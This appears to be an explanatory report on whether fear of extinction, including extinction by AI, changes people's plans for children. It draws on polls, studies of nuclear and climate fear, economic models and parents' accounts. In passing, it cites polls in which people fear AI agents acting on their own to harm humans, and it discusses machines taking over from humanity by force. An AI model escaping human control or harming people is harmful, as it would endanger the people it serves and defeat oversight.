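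Schubert and colleagues repeated their main result in three samples. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad, but did not repeat the three-way comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within the next 100 years a bad outcome. Fewer than one in ten called it good, and the rest said it was neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two concern more than the victims, which fits Scheffler's view quite well.

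Participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5% in both American samples and 15% in the Chinese one. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority, the median answers were higher, at 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In a separate American survey, people ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transportation and car crashes.

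One experiment tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid by first asking people about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. It made no detectable difference to how they chose between preventing extinction and spending on things like schools and hospitals. The researchers collected all these answers between 2022 and 2024, before Coxon's resignation and the alarm of September 2026, so they don't show what people thought afterwards.

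### AI systems as heirs

Some people who work on intelligent machines think that if humans went extinct, the machines could be our descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book on the subject *Mind Children*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for a succession from humanity to AI and not fear it.

The most careful argument for this view accepts that human deaths matter. If AI killed everyone, more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, which would be a disaster for them whatever came next. But it might not be the end of intelligent life. Each human generation is eventually replaced by people it never meets, and on this view conscious machines that went on learning, making things and enjoying their existence could take the place of future human generations. Anyone who judges the future by total well-being, regardless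 of who has it, would have to count the machines' well-being too. If the machines were numerous and happy enough, the total could exceed what humans would have achieved.

This argument depends on the machines being conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that they would be. A civilization of machines that felt nothing could build cities and prove theorems, but it would contain no well-being. The comparison with human generations is also too generous if the machines take over by force, because children usually succeed their parents by outliving them, not by killing them.

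Scheffler considers a similar case in a footnote, in which human beings are about to disappear but a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on earth. If this restored our confidence in what we do, then perhaps we care about the survival of persons in general and not of humans in particular. Or perhaps we care about the survival of our values, in which case successors would help only if they shared those values, and nonhumans who did might do just as well as humans. He thinks most of us hope later generations will share our values, but want humanity to survive even though we know its values will change in ways we wouldn't always welcome. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good, partly because we wouldn't feel we had a place in its future.

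AI systems might be less alien than the species he imagines, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A machine successor could know James's novel and might finish a proof that a human began. How comforting this is would depend on what a person had hoped to leave behind. The mathematician might find it fairly consoling, but the cancer researcher would not, because machines don't get cancer. The question in the title of Seana Shiffrin's reply to Scheffler, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", also applies to machine successors. They might preserve the things humans valued with no one left to appreciate them, or they might care about things of their own that we would find incomprehensible.

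In a variation on the infertility scenario, births stop but no one dies early, and kind, conscious machines look after the last humans and then inherit the earth. This is the strongest case for AI heirs, because there is no killing to object to. People who could accept this future care mainly that intelligent life goes on, while those who would still find it unbearable care about human beings in particular. It is difficult to see what argument could show that the second group is mistaken.

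The catastrophe that worries parents would, in most versions, kill their children. No machine civilization, however happy, would make up for that to the people who loved those children.

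## Whether fear of nuclear war or climate change has reduced births

Scheffler could only guess how people would feel about having children if they expected the world to end, but many people have lived with a milder version of that expectation. During the Cold War, many Americans thought a nuclear war was likely, and many young people today are frightened of what climate change will do. If such fears reduce births, the effect should appear in birth records, though it may be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the same period.

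### Saving less for a doubtful future

The best evidence that people acted on the fear of nuclear war concerns saving. The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that people who expect a catastrophic war have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance of such a war in each decade would expect a one in eight chance of reaching a pension that starts in thirty years, before counting other causes of death.

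Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added a measure of the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard economic equation for explaining the American private saving rate. One measure was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. Another was an index of how much the press wrote about nuclear war. In every test, a greater perceived threat went with a much lower saving rate, but Slemrod didn't consider the tests conclusive.

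He was right to be cautious. The clock reflects the views of a few editors, which savers may not share. Its hands also moved only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so anything else that changed at about the same time, such as inflation or taxes, could produce a similar pattern.

Slemrod's later work with the political scientist Bruce Russett avoids this problem by comparing individuals. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was 50% or higher, and by 1989 only 29% did. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that the more likely people thought nuclear war was, the less likely they were to be adding to their savings rather than spending them. More fearful people also planned to save less, relative to what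 they were already saving. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, and they say it broadly fits evidence from other comparisons over time and between countries.

These surveys still can't show that the fear came first. A man who has lost his job may spend his savings and also become gloomier about the world, and statistical controls can correct for this only to the extent that the survey measured it. The Cold War was also ending by 1990, so people who still expected a nuclear war may have been unusual in other ways.

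Even if fear reduces saving, it isn't obvious how it would affect births. Someone who stops saving has more money to spend now and can start saving again next year. But a person who expects to have little time left might either decide that a baby isn't worth the hard first years or want one as soon as possible.

### Births during the Cold War

The overall record doesn't suggest that nuclear fear greatly reduced births. The American fertility rate peaked in 1957 at more than 3.5 children per woman. The Doomsday Clock stood at two minutes to midnight from 1953 to 1960, its closest setting of the Cold War. In 1972, when the clock was at twelve minutes, the rate was only about two. Fertility was higher when the clock was closer to midnight, but these dates alone don't show that the threat of nuclear war led people to have more children.

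Economists have other explanations for the baby boom. Doepke, Hazan and Maoz argue that many women who took jobs during the Second World War kept working afterward, and that competition from them led younger women to leave work and start families earlier. Chabé-Ferret and Gobbi, in *Economic Uncertainty and Fertility Cycles*, compare women from different states and generations and find that those who lived through more volatile incomes had fewer children over their lives. On this account, the boom was due in good part to the stability that followed the Depression and the war. The boom does show that a society can keep having children under a serious threat, but either cause could have hidden a modest reduction in births from nuclear fear.

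It is harder to say how serious the parents thought the threat was. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of Americans. In the early 1950s, the average person put the chance of another world war at 50/50, and people overwhelmingly thought it would be nuclear. That is a higher probability than most AI researchers give for extinction. But only about 40% of people then rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, compared with about 70% in the early 1980s, and 68% thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage.

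The parents of the baby boom often expected a war, but many expected their families to live through it, so they are a weak precedent for a couple who think AI might kill everyone. Americans of the early 1980s are a closer match. On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people surveyed in Chicago put it at one in two. Fiske points out that since most didn't expect to survive such a war, they in effect put their own chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three.

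People seldom worried about nuclear war, though a patient who heard those odds from a doctor would be badly upset. Fiske sums up their response as "Most people do nothing." She was writing about petitions, donations and letters to politicians, and she says people didn't act partly because they didn't expect their efforts to have any effect. Couples can decide for themselves whether to have a baby, so her review doesn't show that the fear left births unchanged. But a danger that people rarely thought about probably didn't affect many births.

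### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis provides a sharper test because the danger rose and fell within two weeks. In *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, Raschky and Wang (2012) compared changes in births between American states that faced different risks, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If births in these states would otherwise have moved together, any gap that opened after the crisis is an estimate of how the extra risk affected births.

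Raschky and Wang found that after the Cuban missile crisis, births rose in states closer to Cuba and in states with more military installations, which the Soviet Union would presumably have attacked. The published version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), also reports that births rose in states with more installations, but it reports that births fell in states farther from Cuba. The same comparison between states can support either description of the effect of distance, depending on which states are the baseline. According to a passage quoted in Lawrence's *We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (2018), the crisis had no effect on births on average, and the surges came eight to ten months afterward.

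The economists suggest that people who thought they might die very soon had more sex or took less care to avoid pregnancy, while those who thought they would probably survive and have to endure the aftermath had fewer babies. This is plausible, but birth records don't show what people were thinking. The crisis also moved troops around the country, which may have affected births near bases for reasons unrelated to fear. And a baby conceived in a frightening week isn't good evidence that its parents had weighed the risks of the next twenty years and decided to have a child anyway.

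Other disasters have raised births in some cases and lowered them in others. The table combines the studies Lawrence quotes with those that *Reduction in live births in Japan* and *Family Planning in the Sierra Leone Ebola Outbreak* describe.

| Event | Births afterward |
|---|---|
| Attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Rose in New York |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Fell about nine months later in several European countries |
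| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Rose in Oklahoma County |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Women in areas with more deaths were more likely to have another child |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Fell by an average of 10% over two years in Fukushima City |
| Zika outbreak in Brazil | Fell in areas with more cases of microcephaly, a birth defect |
| Hurricane and severe storm warnings | Fell |

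Births fell after Chernobyl, Fukushima and Zika, when parents had reason to fear that a baby would be born ill. Researchers generally attributed the Chernobyl decline to anxiety, and a Finnish team thought public concern about fallout was a more likely cause than the radiation itself. Births rose after several events that killed people suddenly. This may mean that fear of having a sick child deters people from having children more than fear of dying does. But the storm warnings don't fit this pattern, and after the tsunami some parents probably tried for another child because they had lost one.

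Fear of nuclear war also came and went. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* describes how Americans worried more about a third world war when the great powers made threats or moved troops, and less when things were calm. A couple frightened by a crisis could try for a baby a few months later, once the fear had passed, so such fears can delay births without reducing the number of children people eventually have.

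There is little research to settle these questions. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles on how people have responded to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. It found only some evidence that the field was developing beyond isolated studies.

A recent survey from Poland, which borders Ukraine, suggests that war still affects how people think about having children. Of the 1,092 people surveyed for *Determinants of fertility intentions in a low-fertility region of Central Europe*, 32.3% said the war in Ukraine influenced their fertility decisions and 62.8% said it didn't. The survey doesn't separate fear of nuclear weapons from fear of invasion or higher prices, and it relies on people's own accounts of their decisions.

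### What young people say about climate change

Alexander's moral argument that climate change is a poor reason to stay childless doesn't address how many people stay childless because of it. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman et al., 2021) reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 39% of whom said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. In a survey of 15,793 Americans in the same age group, published in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in 2024, the figure was 52%.

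These surveys are large, but "hesitant" can describe both people who have decided never to have children and people who feel uneasy about it but will have three. The question also mentions climate change, so respondents may connect it with having children for the first time. And many 16-year-olds would be hesitant about having children even without climate change.

Even a large amount of hesitation could have a small effect on births. Suppose that one in ten of the hesitant Americans eventually has one child fewer than they otherwise would, while the others have as many as they would have had anyway. The average number of children per person then falls by

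0.52 × 0.1 = 0.052,

or about 3% of the present American rate of roughly 1.6 children per woman. If half of the hesitant had one child fewer, the fall would be about 16%. The survey can't tell us which is closer, and most of the people who took part are still young enough to change their minds.

Polls produce lower figures when they ask whether people want fewer children than when they ask whether people are hesitant to have them. Population Matters (2021), a British charity that campaigns for smaller families, reported that 32% of people aged 18 to 24 wanted fewer children or none because of what they understood about the environment, and 31% said the environmental harm of having children had influenced them in the same way. The charity has an interest in such results, although the polling company Yonder used a representative sample of British adults.

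Someone may stay childless because they fear the world will be bad for a child. The second answer adds the concern that another person will use energy and land and make the world slightly worse for everyone else. A survey that combines the two motives can't show how many people are deterred by the prospect of catastrophe itself.

### Whether worried people have fewer children

The systematic review *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* (Dillarstone, Brown and Flores, 2023) found that people more concerned about climate change typically had less positive attitudes toward having children and wanted fewer or none, according to Climate-ADAPT. The evidence came mainly from rich countries. Stanford Global Health (2023) lists four main worries: the child's uncertain future, the ecological impact of having children, whether parents could meet their family's needs, and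 environmental politics.

A later review, *From conception to care*, found the same connection between concern and lower fertility intentions, again mostly in European research. It included 33 articles on how the climate crisis affects people's right to have children, only one of which represented Africa. The reviews help explain people's reasons but are much less useful for estimating how many births those reasons prevent, because a fertility intention is only what someone says about having children. People who intend to have two children may become infertile or fail to find a partner, and those who intend to have none sometimes conceive by accident or fall in love with someone who wants a family.

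Researchers have to follow the same people for years to learn about births. In *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024) followed a random sample of thousands of British men and women who had no children at the start. Those committed to a green lifestyle were substantially less likely to have a child later. The study used a probit model to estimate each person's chance of having a child during the study, and a Weibull survival model to estimate how soon people have one. The survival model can use data from people who were still childless when the records stopped.

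This is the strongest evidence that environmental concern reduces actual births, though Powdthavee and colleagues say only that it is "consistent with" that idea. People who live greener lives may also differ in how much they want children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the greenest childless adults never wanted children, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that half of those who do want children have one during the study. Then 30% of the greenest group and 40% of the others become parents. The greenest adults are a quarter less likely to have a child, even though concern for the planet hasn't prevented any births. Researchers can adjust for age or education if the survey recorded them, but adjusting for a lifelong lack of interest in having children is much harder.

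It is also hard to tell which way the cause runs, because having children changes how people live. Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour*, tested the theory that having a baby makes people greener by making them think about what they will leave behind. Using a British survey of 18,176 people, they found that a new child was associated with a small decrease in a few environmental behaviors. Parenthood itself therefore partly explains why parents look slightly less green than childless people. Powdthavee and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by starting with people who had no children, although couples already planning a family might have changed their behavior in advance, for example by buying a bigger car.

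*Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) notes that little is known about how environmental worries and births affect each other, partly because few studies have followed people for long enough. A short study also can't tell someone who will have a baby at 38 from someone who never will. If worried people mainly delay, births fall at first and partly recover later.

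A green lifestyle is also a poor measure of fear, since people can recycle everything and feel cheerful about the future, or be terrified and still fly abroad every summer. The British result may reflect a wish not to add to environmental damage more than an expectation of catastrophe.

### Stories about the future

A distant threat could affect births by changing what couples expect of the future, even though most have more pressing concerns, such as rent. The Italian demographer Daniele Vignoli and his colleagues have proposed that people decide whether to have children partly on the basis of "narratives of the future." A couple can't calculate what the next twenty years will be like, so they rely on a story about it, pieced together from their own plans and from what they hear from relatives, friends and the news. Two couples with the same income and the same apartment might then choose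 differently because one expects things to improve and the other expects to lose everything.

An experiment in Norway tested part of this idea in the fall of 2019. According to the Institute for Family Studies, Trude Lappegård and her colleagues, including Vignoli, randomly assigned people to read a negative economic scenario, a positive one or nothing, and then asked about their plans for children. Fertility intentions were lower among those who read the negative scenario than among those who read nothing, and higher among those who read the positive one.

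Random assignment deals with the main weakness of the British panel study. People who never wanted children were about equally likely to end up in each group, so they can't explain the difference. Reading alone can't explain it either, since the two scenarios moved people in opposite directions. But participants answered soon after reading and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Reading a gloomy scenario might change what people say that day without changing whether they have a baby three years later. The scenarios were also about the economy, so the results may not apply to fears about the end of the world.

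The experiment shows that a story about the future can change intentions, but it didn't track births. The panel study did, but it can't show that concern about the future caused the difference. Together they make an effect on births more believable, but they don't establish how large it is.

The theory does help explain why people with decent jobs might still hesitate to have children. The Economic Hardship Reporting Project (2026) published an essay arguing that Americans now of childbearing age have learned to distrust the future. Older millennials started work during the Great Recession, and members of Gen Z lived through the pandemic and now compete with AI for entry-level jobs. The essay interprets recent history but doesn't test the theory, and a similar list of misfortunes would have wrongly predicted a baby bust in 1950. But that comparison may support the theory, because many parents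 in 1950 could remember much worse times and had reason to think life was getting better.

### Applying the evidence to AI

Climate change mostly does its harm gradually and unequally. *A systematic review of the effects of chronic, slow-onset climate change*, by Burrows, Denckla and colleagues, covers 57 studies of conditions that people live with for years, such as drought and rising temperatures. The Climate News reports that people in Zambia and Ethiopia decided against having children for reasons that Dillarstone and colleagues did not find in richer countries, such as needing to feed their families as harvests declined. A family in that position can move, or have two children instead of five so that there is more food for each person. Neither would help against an AI catastrophe that killed everyone at once.

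The wish not to add to the damage has no real equivalent for AI either, because another child will use energy and land but won't make a superintelligence more dangerous. If that wish accounts for much of the British result, fear of AI would reduce births less than the result suggests, even among equally worried people.

Nuclear war is a better comparison than climate change for a sudden AI disaster. In the years when Americans expected to die in a nuclear war, there is evidence that those who feared it saved less, but no good evidence that they had fewer children. People who use AI every day, and read that it is improving every few months, may find its risks harder to put out of mind than the threat of nuclear war was, because nuclear weapons were not part of ordinary work.

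Births seem to have fallen most clearly when parents feared that a child would be born ill, and the missile crisis study suggests that people avoid pregnancy when they expect to survive but live in worse conditions. If that is right, the prospect of a child growing up without work, or in a world that people no longer controlled, might deter parents more than the prospect of extinction. Fears about work could also affect many couples who have never heard of p(doom) and would find the idea of extinction by AI absurd.

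## What surveys show about AI and plans for children

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. When other surveys asked people what keeps them from having children, the most common answers concerned money, work and housing. Neither kind of survey shows how many people have changed their plans for children because of AI.

### How many people are worried

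CNN's article on frightened parents, as carried by Vesti.bg, reports that 64% of Americans think AI is somewhat or very likely to become powerful enough to pose a serious threat to humanity's survival. The article attributes the figure to opinion polls from early September or before, so some people may have answered before Coxon resigned on 8 September. Someone can agree and still think extinction is unlikely, since nuclear weapons have been powerful enough to threaten humanity for decades without destroying it.

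Other pollsters' figures range from 27% to 73%, at least partly because they asked different questions. The lowest comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the highest from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The table also includes a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and a result from Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

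| Date | View | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten civilization | 61% | Reuters |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% (registered voters) | Jain |
| By early September 2026 | AI is likely to become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival | 64% | Vesti.bg |
| 13–15 September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
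| Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

A woman with a p(doom) of 5% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate, and Jain's pollsters that extinction isn't likely. She would be in the worried majority in the first two polls and the unworried majority in the third.

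The surveys in the table asked different questions, so we can't use them to tell whether fear has grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it is 44%.

It is hard to know how literally to take the most extreme answers. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across the United States and five other countries was 12%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Those shares are large, given that few AI researchers hold this view. Some people may have been expressing alarm rather than making a forecast. The answer also doesn't include a date, so someone who expects AI to destroy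 humanity in 500 years could choose it and still consistently plan to have children.

Not everyone who fears for human survival is afraid of a machine that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

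### Whether parents are more afraid

CNN's article says the threat hits mothers especially hard, but the evidence for this is mostly interviews. The closest polling result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a survey of 1,397 adults. It found that 44% of women were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 32% of men. This gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

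People young enough to be planning families were about as concerned as older people. The share who were very concerned was 35% in Gen Z, 39% among millennials, 36% in Gen X and 39% among baby boomers.

Quinnipiac's March tables divide people by party, sex, education, generation, income and knowledge of AI, but not by whether they have children. The difference between men and women could therefore be just as large among people without children. The question also covered every kind of concern about AI, including cheating at school and lost jobs. The Blaze asked Politico for more information about who took part in its September poll but received no reply by deadline.

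Pollsters could compare parents with childless people of the same sex and age. The results might still understate how much having a child adds to a person's fear, because people who are hopeful about the future may be more likely to have children.

Many parents worry about harms from technology other than extinction. In a YouGov survey of Americans, 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Julie Scelfo, a mother of three who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, told CNN that her organization would rather deal with the harms that children already face.

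### Probability and greatest worry

In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

By subtraction, about 2% of voters thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, so roughly a third of those who prioritized AI expected extinction, compared with 27% of everyone else. The difference is small, and rounding makes it uncertain, but it suggests that many voters who prioritize AI do so for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills.

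The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. With only two choices, a voter who fears extinction may still name the cost of living and health care, because they affect her now and she thinks politicians can do something about them. She may also doubt that anyone can stop AI.

In an earlier American poll that asked for the most likely cause of extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These answers don't show how likely people thought extinction from AI was. Someone who put the chance at 12% for nuclear war and 10% for AI would have chosen nuclear war, despite having a fairly high p(doom).

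The same problem affects surveys of AI researchers. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that AI will flood the internet with lies and puts the chance of extinction at 15%. If asked for her greatest worry, she might reasonably choose the lies, because she can already see them spreading. So a survey in which very few researchers named extinction as their greatest worry wouldn't necessarily contradict the 2023 survey, in which many put the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 10%.

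In YouGov's survey, people who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as likely as Americans overall to be concerned about a technology ending the human race (43% compared with 41%). Most of them have probably never trained an AI model, so the result may not apply to people who build AI.

For a couple deciding whether to have a child, how likely a danger is matters more than where it ranks among their worries. A danger they rank fifth could still shorten the child's expected life by years, while the one they worry about most might barely shorten it.

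### Reasons for not having children

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think about fewer people choosing to have children?* reports that the share of childless Americans under 50 who say they are unlikely to ever have children rose from 37% in 2018 to 47% in 2023. Fear of extinction by AI can't explain much of this increase, because few people had heard the argument before 2023.

Of the people who said they were unlikely to have children, 57% said a major reason was that they didn't want them. Some of them might agree that AI is another reason not to have children, but it wouldn't have changed their plans.

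The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), the UN's sexual and reproductive health agency, has surveyed more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. According to UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026), respondents most often named financial security, stable employment and housing as obstacles to having children. Almost 80% said having a partner was an important precondition. About a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 wanted a partner but were single and not dating. Women rated every barrier to having children as more important than men did.

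AI isn't among the obstacles that UNFPA highlights, but people who were thinking of it might have chosen another answer. An illustrator losing commissions to AI could choose "stable employment", and a survey that offered "the state of the world" as a reason would group people who fear AI with people who fear war. UNFPA also surveyed only people with internet access, which leaves out many of the world's poorest.

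Most people in the UNFPA survey still want a family. Among those aged 35 to 39 without children, 79% of men and 72% of women said they wanted to become parents. A new fear might change their plans, but most of them already face more ordinary obstacles.

### Economic effects

AI could affect births through people's incomes even if nobody feared extinction. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Gen Z was more likely to expect this than baby boomers were (81% compared with 66%). Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become especially skeptical about AI, including its effect on jobs.

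People are less pessimistic about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. The figure was higher, at 41%, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether they worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. A couple worried about their own pay may wait to have children until they feel secure, but saving more money may not reassure a couple who are more worried that their child will never find work.

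*Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes four ways AI might affect births, the first of which is through work. Earlier research found that people have fewer children when they are unemployed or have insecure contracts. Industrial robots also hurt American men's job prospects, making them less likely to marry and shifting births outside marriage. AI may affect a different group, because women and educated workers more often have jobs that it could change. Many of these jobs could also benefit from AI, so it might raise or lower a couple's income.

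AI could also save parents time. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks. They put the figure at 44% for housework but only 28% for caregiving.

The other three channels are dating, medicine and information:

- Dating apps may increasingly match people with similar educations. Graduates could then form couples who can afford children later, while people with less education or insecure work struggle to find partners.
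- Fertility clinics already use AI to help select embryos and plan hormone treatment. If this raises success rates, waiting until 38 will be less risky, but mainly for people who can get the treatment.
- Social media feeds influence what people believe about the right age for children and how much they cost. Adserà says that researchers need to study whether this changes births.

Warnings about extinction could reach people through those feeds too. But Adserà is mainly concerned that AI will widen existing differences in who can have the children they want. She doesn't predict whether total births will rise or fall.

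In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) uses an economic model to predict that births will rise modestly as better AI makes workers more productive and raises their wages. The effect is modest partly because higher wages make couples richer but also make it more expensive to take time off work to look after a child.

A simplified version shows how closely these effects can balance. Suppose that each child takes a fraction k of the couple's working time and that their full-time wage is w. With n children, they give up knw in wages. If wages are their only income and they always devote a fixed share a of their full-time wage to children, then

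knw = aw, so n = a ÷ k.

The wage cancels out, so the couple would have the same number of children however much they could earn. In Yango's full model, the gain in income has the slightly larger effect.

His result reverses if AI can replace workers easily enough, because wages then fall and births fall with them. Yango considers this implausible because AI would have to replace workers much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But people who expect superintelligence predict that it will, so they should worry about the case Yango sets aside. Estimates from today's economy may not be much use for predicting the future they expect.

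Daniel Hess, who has six children and wants birth rates to rise, expects AI to lower them. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, he argues that AI could cut young graduates' pay and that companion chatbots could keep them from dating. He notes that births fell after television and smartphones spread. The smartphone comparison is weak on its own because the first iPhone went on sale just before a severe recession, which could also explain the fall. His point about dating deserves more attention because many people in UNFPA's survey already wanted a partner but weren't looking for one.

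### How to measure the effect

If pollsters asked only "Has AI made you less likely to have children?", a translator who is losing clients could say yes, and so could a woman who expects everyone to die by 2035. Pollsters need to distinguish these answers because a guaranteed income might change the translator's mind but would not address the woman's concern.

A better survey would start by asking people how many children they want and expect to have, and why, before it mentioned AI. It could then ask two questions in random order:

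- If you knew that AI would never cause human extinction, would you plan to have more children, fewer or the same number?
- If you knew that AI would never make it harder for you or your children to earn a living, would you plan to have more children, fewer or the same number?

The survey should also ask respondents to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will kill everyone before a child born next year turns 18. This would tie the fear to a specific period and let researchers check whether people with higher estimates plan smaller families.

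Researchers would then have to follow the same people for several years and count births. National totals wouldn't be enough, because a further fall after 2026 wouldn't show that AI was responsible. The world average had already fallen from about five births per woman in the 1950s and 1960s to just above two in 2024, according to UN News' *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams*.

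The best starting point would be a long-running study that recorded people's plans for children before September 2026. Researchers could check whether people who became more frightened of AI also changed their plans. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones would largely solve the problem of those who never wanted children, since they would have said so both times. Researchers would still need to ask about work, because losing a job could affect both people's fear of AI and their plans.

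The study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of people who aren't afraid of AI have a child within three years, compared with 18% of those who are. Researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. That is far more than an ordinary opinion poll includes, but UNFPA surveyed many times that number. If it added the questions about AI to a future survey, it could compare people's plans across dozens of countries, though it would have to contact the same people again to find out who had children.

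## Raising children and planning ahead while expecting a catastrophe

Parents have to choose schools, save money and answer their children's questions. How they do this depends partly on how long they expect the present world to last, given the risk from AI.

### Bringing up children for several futures

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise mostly imagines her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones." She finds it harder to picture the alternatives, such as AI killing many people, more wars and pandemics, or a world of plenty in which people live as computer copies of themselves. She compares the families around her to people in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers when factories were coming. But parents who stopped teaching those trades in 1750 would have stopped too early, because factories took a long time to replace blacksmiths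 and shoemakers.

Wise's children go to an ordinary school, for a reason that doesn't depend on the job market. Her family's experience of the pandemic makes her think they wouldn't be happier at home, even if it became clear that school wasn't useful.

She has made smaller changes, leaning toward "more grasshopper, less ant," after the fable in which the ant stores food for the winter while the grasshopper sings. The family travels more, even when the children miss school, and got kittens. These changes are sensible under uncertainty because they do little harm if the children live to 90, since a child can catch up on a week of school much more easily than on a whole education.

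She hasn't looked into which careers are hardest to automate and would leave that until her children are teenagers. She suspects childcare may be among the hardest. A friend of hers thinks children shouldn't build their self-image around a career, since careers as we know them may disappear.

Other parents replied to *Raising children on the eve of AI* with their own advice. One teaches building and repair skills because they expect people who combine brains with dexterity to stay useful longest. A father of four sons recalled that he had spent hours at a computer from about 1988, and that nobody could have recommended his present job when he was their age, because it didn't exist yet. His experience is a good argument against choosing a child's career early. Another reader suggested getting children used to the idea of having only one child themselves, in case resources run short, but someone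 else objected that this relied on a lot of assumptions.

Parents also disagree about how much contact children should have with AI. Wise worries that her children might fall in love with a chatbot or get into "some weird headspace." One parent keeps the children away from ChatGPT and image generators, and sees no good in letting a child who is proud of drawing make artwork in seconds. Another parent's eight-year-old loves using ChatGPT as a math tutor. The objection about drawing applies more strongly to a program that does the work for a child than to a tutor that helps the child do it.

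Wise quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be doing "sensible and human things" when it arrived, such as teaching, playing tennis and bathing the children. She finds this advice useful but thinks it undervalues trying to prevent the disaster. A reader wondered whether the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would agree with Lewis. They might not, but his advice is about how to live before a bomb falls, and people can follow it without believing the bomb would be bearable.

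As AI development sped up after she wrote the essay, she and her husband became more concerned about how their three children would fare, according to *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025).

### Guilt and background noise

The danger has become constant background noise for Liz Black, who has settled on something close to Lewis's advice. She told CNN, in the report carried by Vesti.bg, that she feels as if a small number of companies are holding everyone hostage. But she is determined not to let "what if" questions consume her, and she concentrates on her son, who sings to her and repeats her reminders to be gentle with other children. She says she has to believe her family has a future. That sounds more like a resolution than a forecast, but anyone whose p(doom) is well below 50% should also think it is probably true.

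Other parents were having a harder time, according to the same report. In online forums, they wrote that they kept questioning reality, wondered what the point was and felt guilty for bringing a child into this world. They shared podcasts and news stories in group chats and tried to work out whether they were falling for exaggerated claims.

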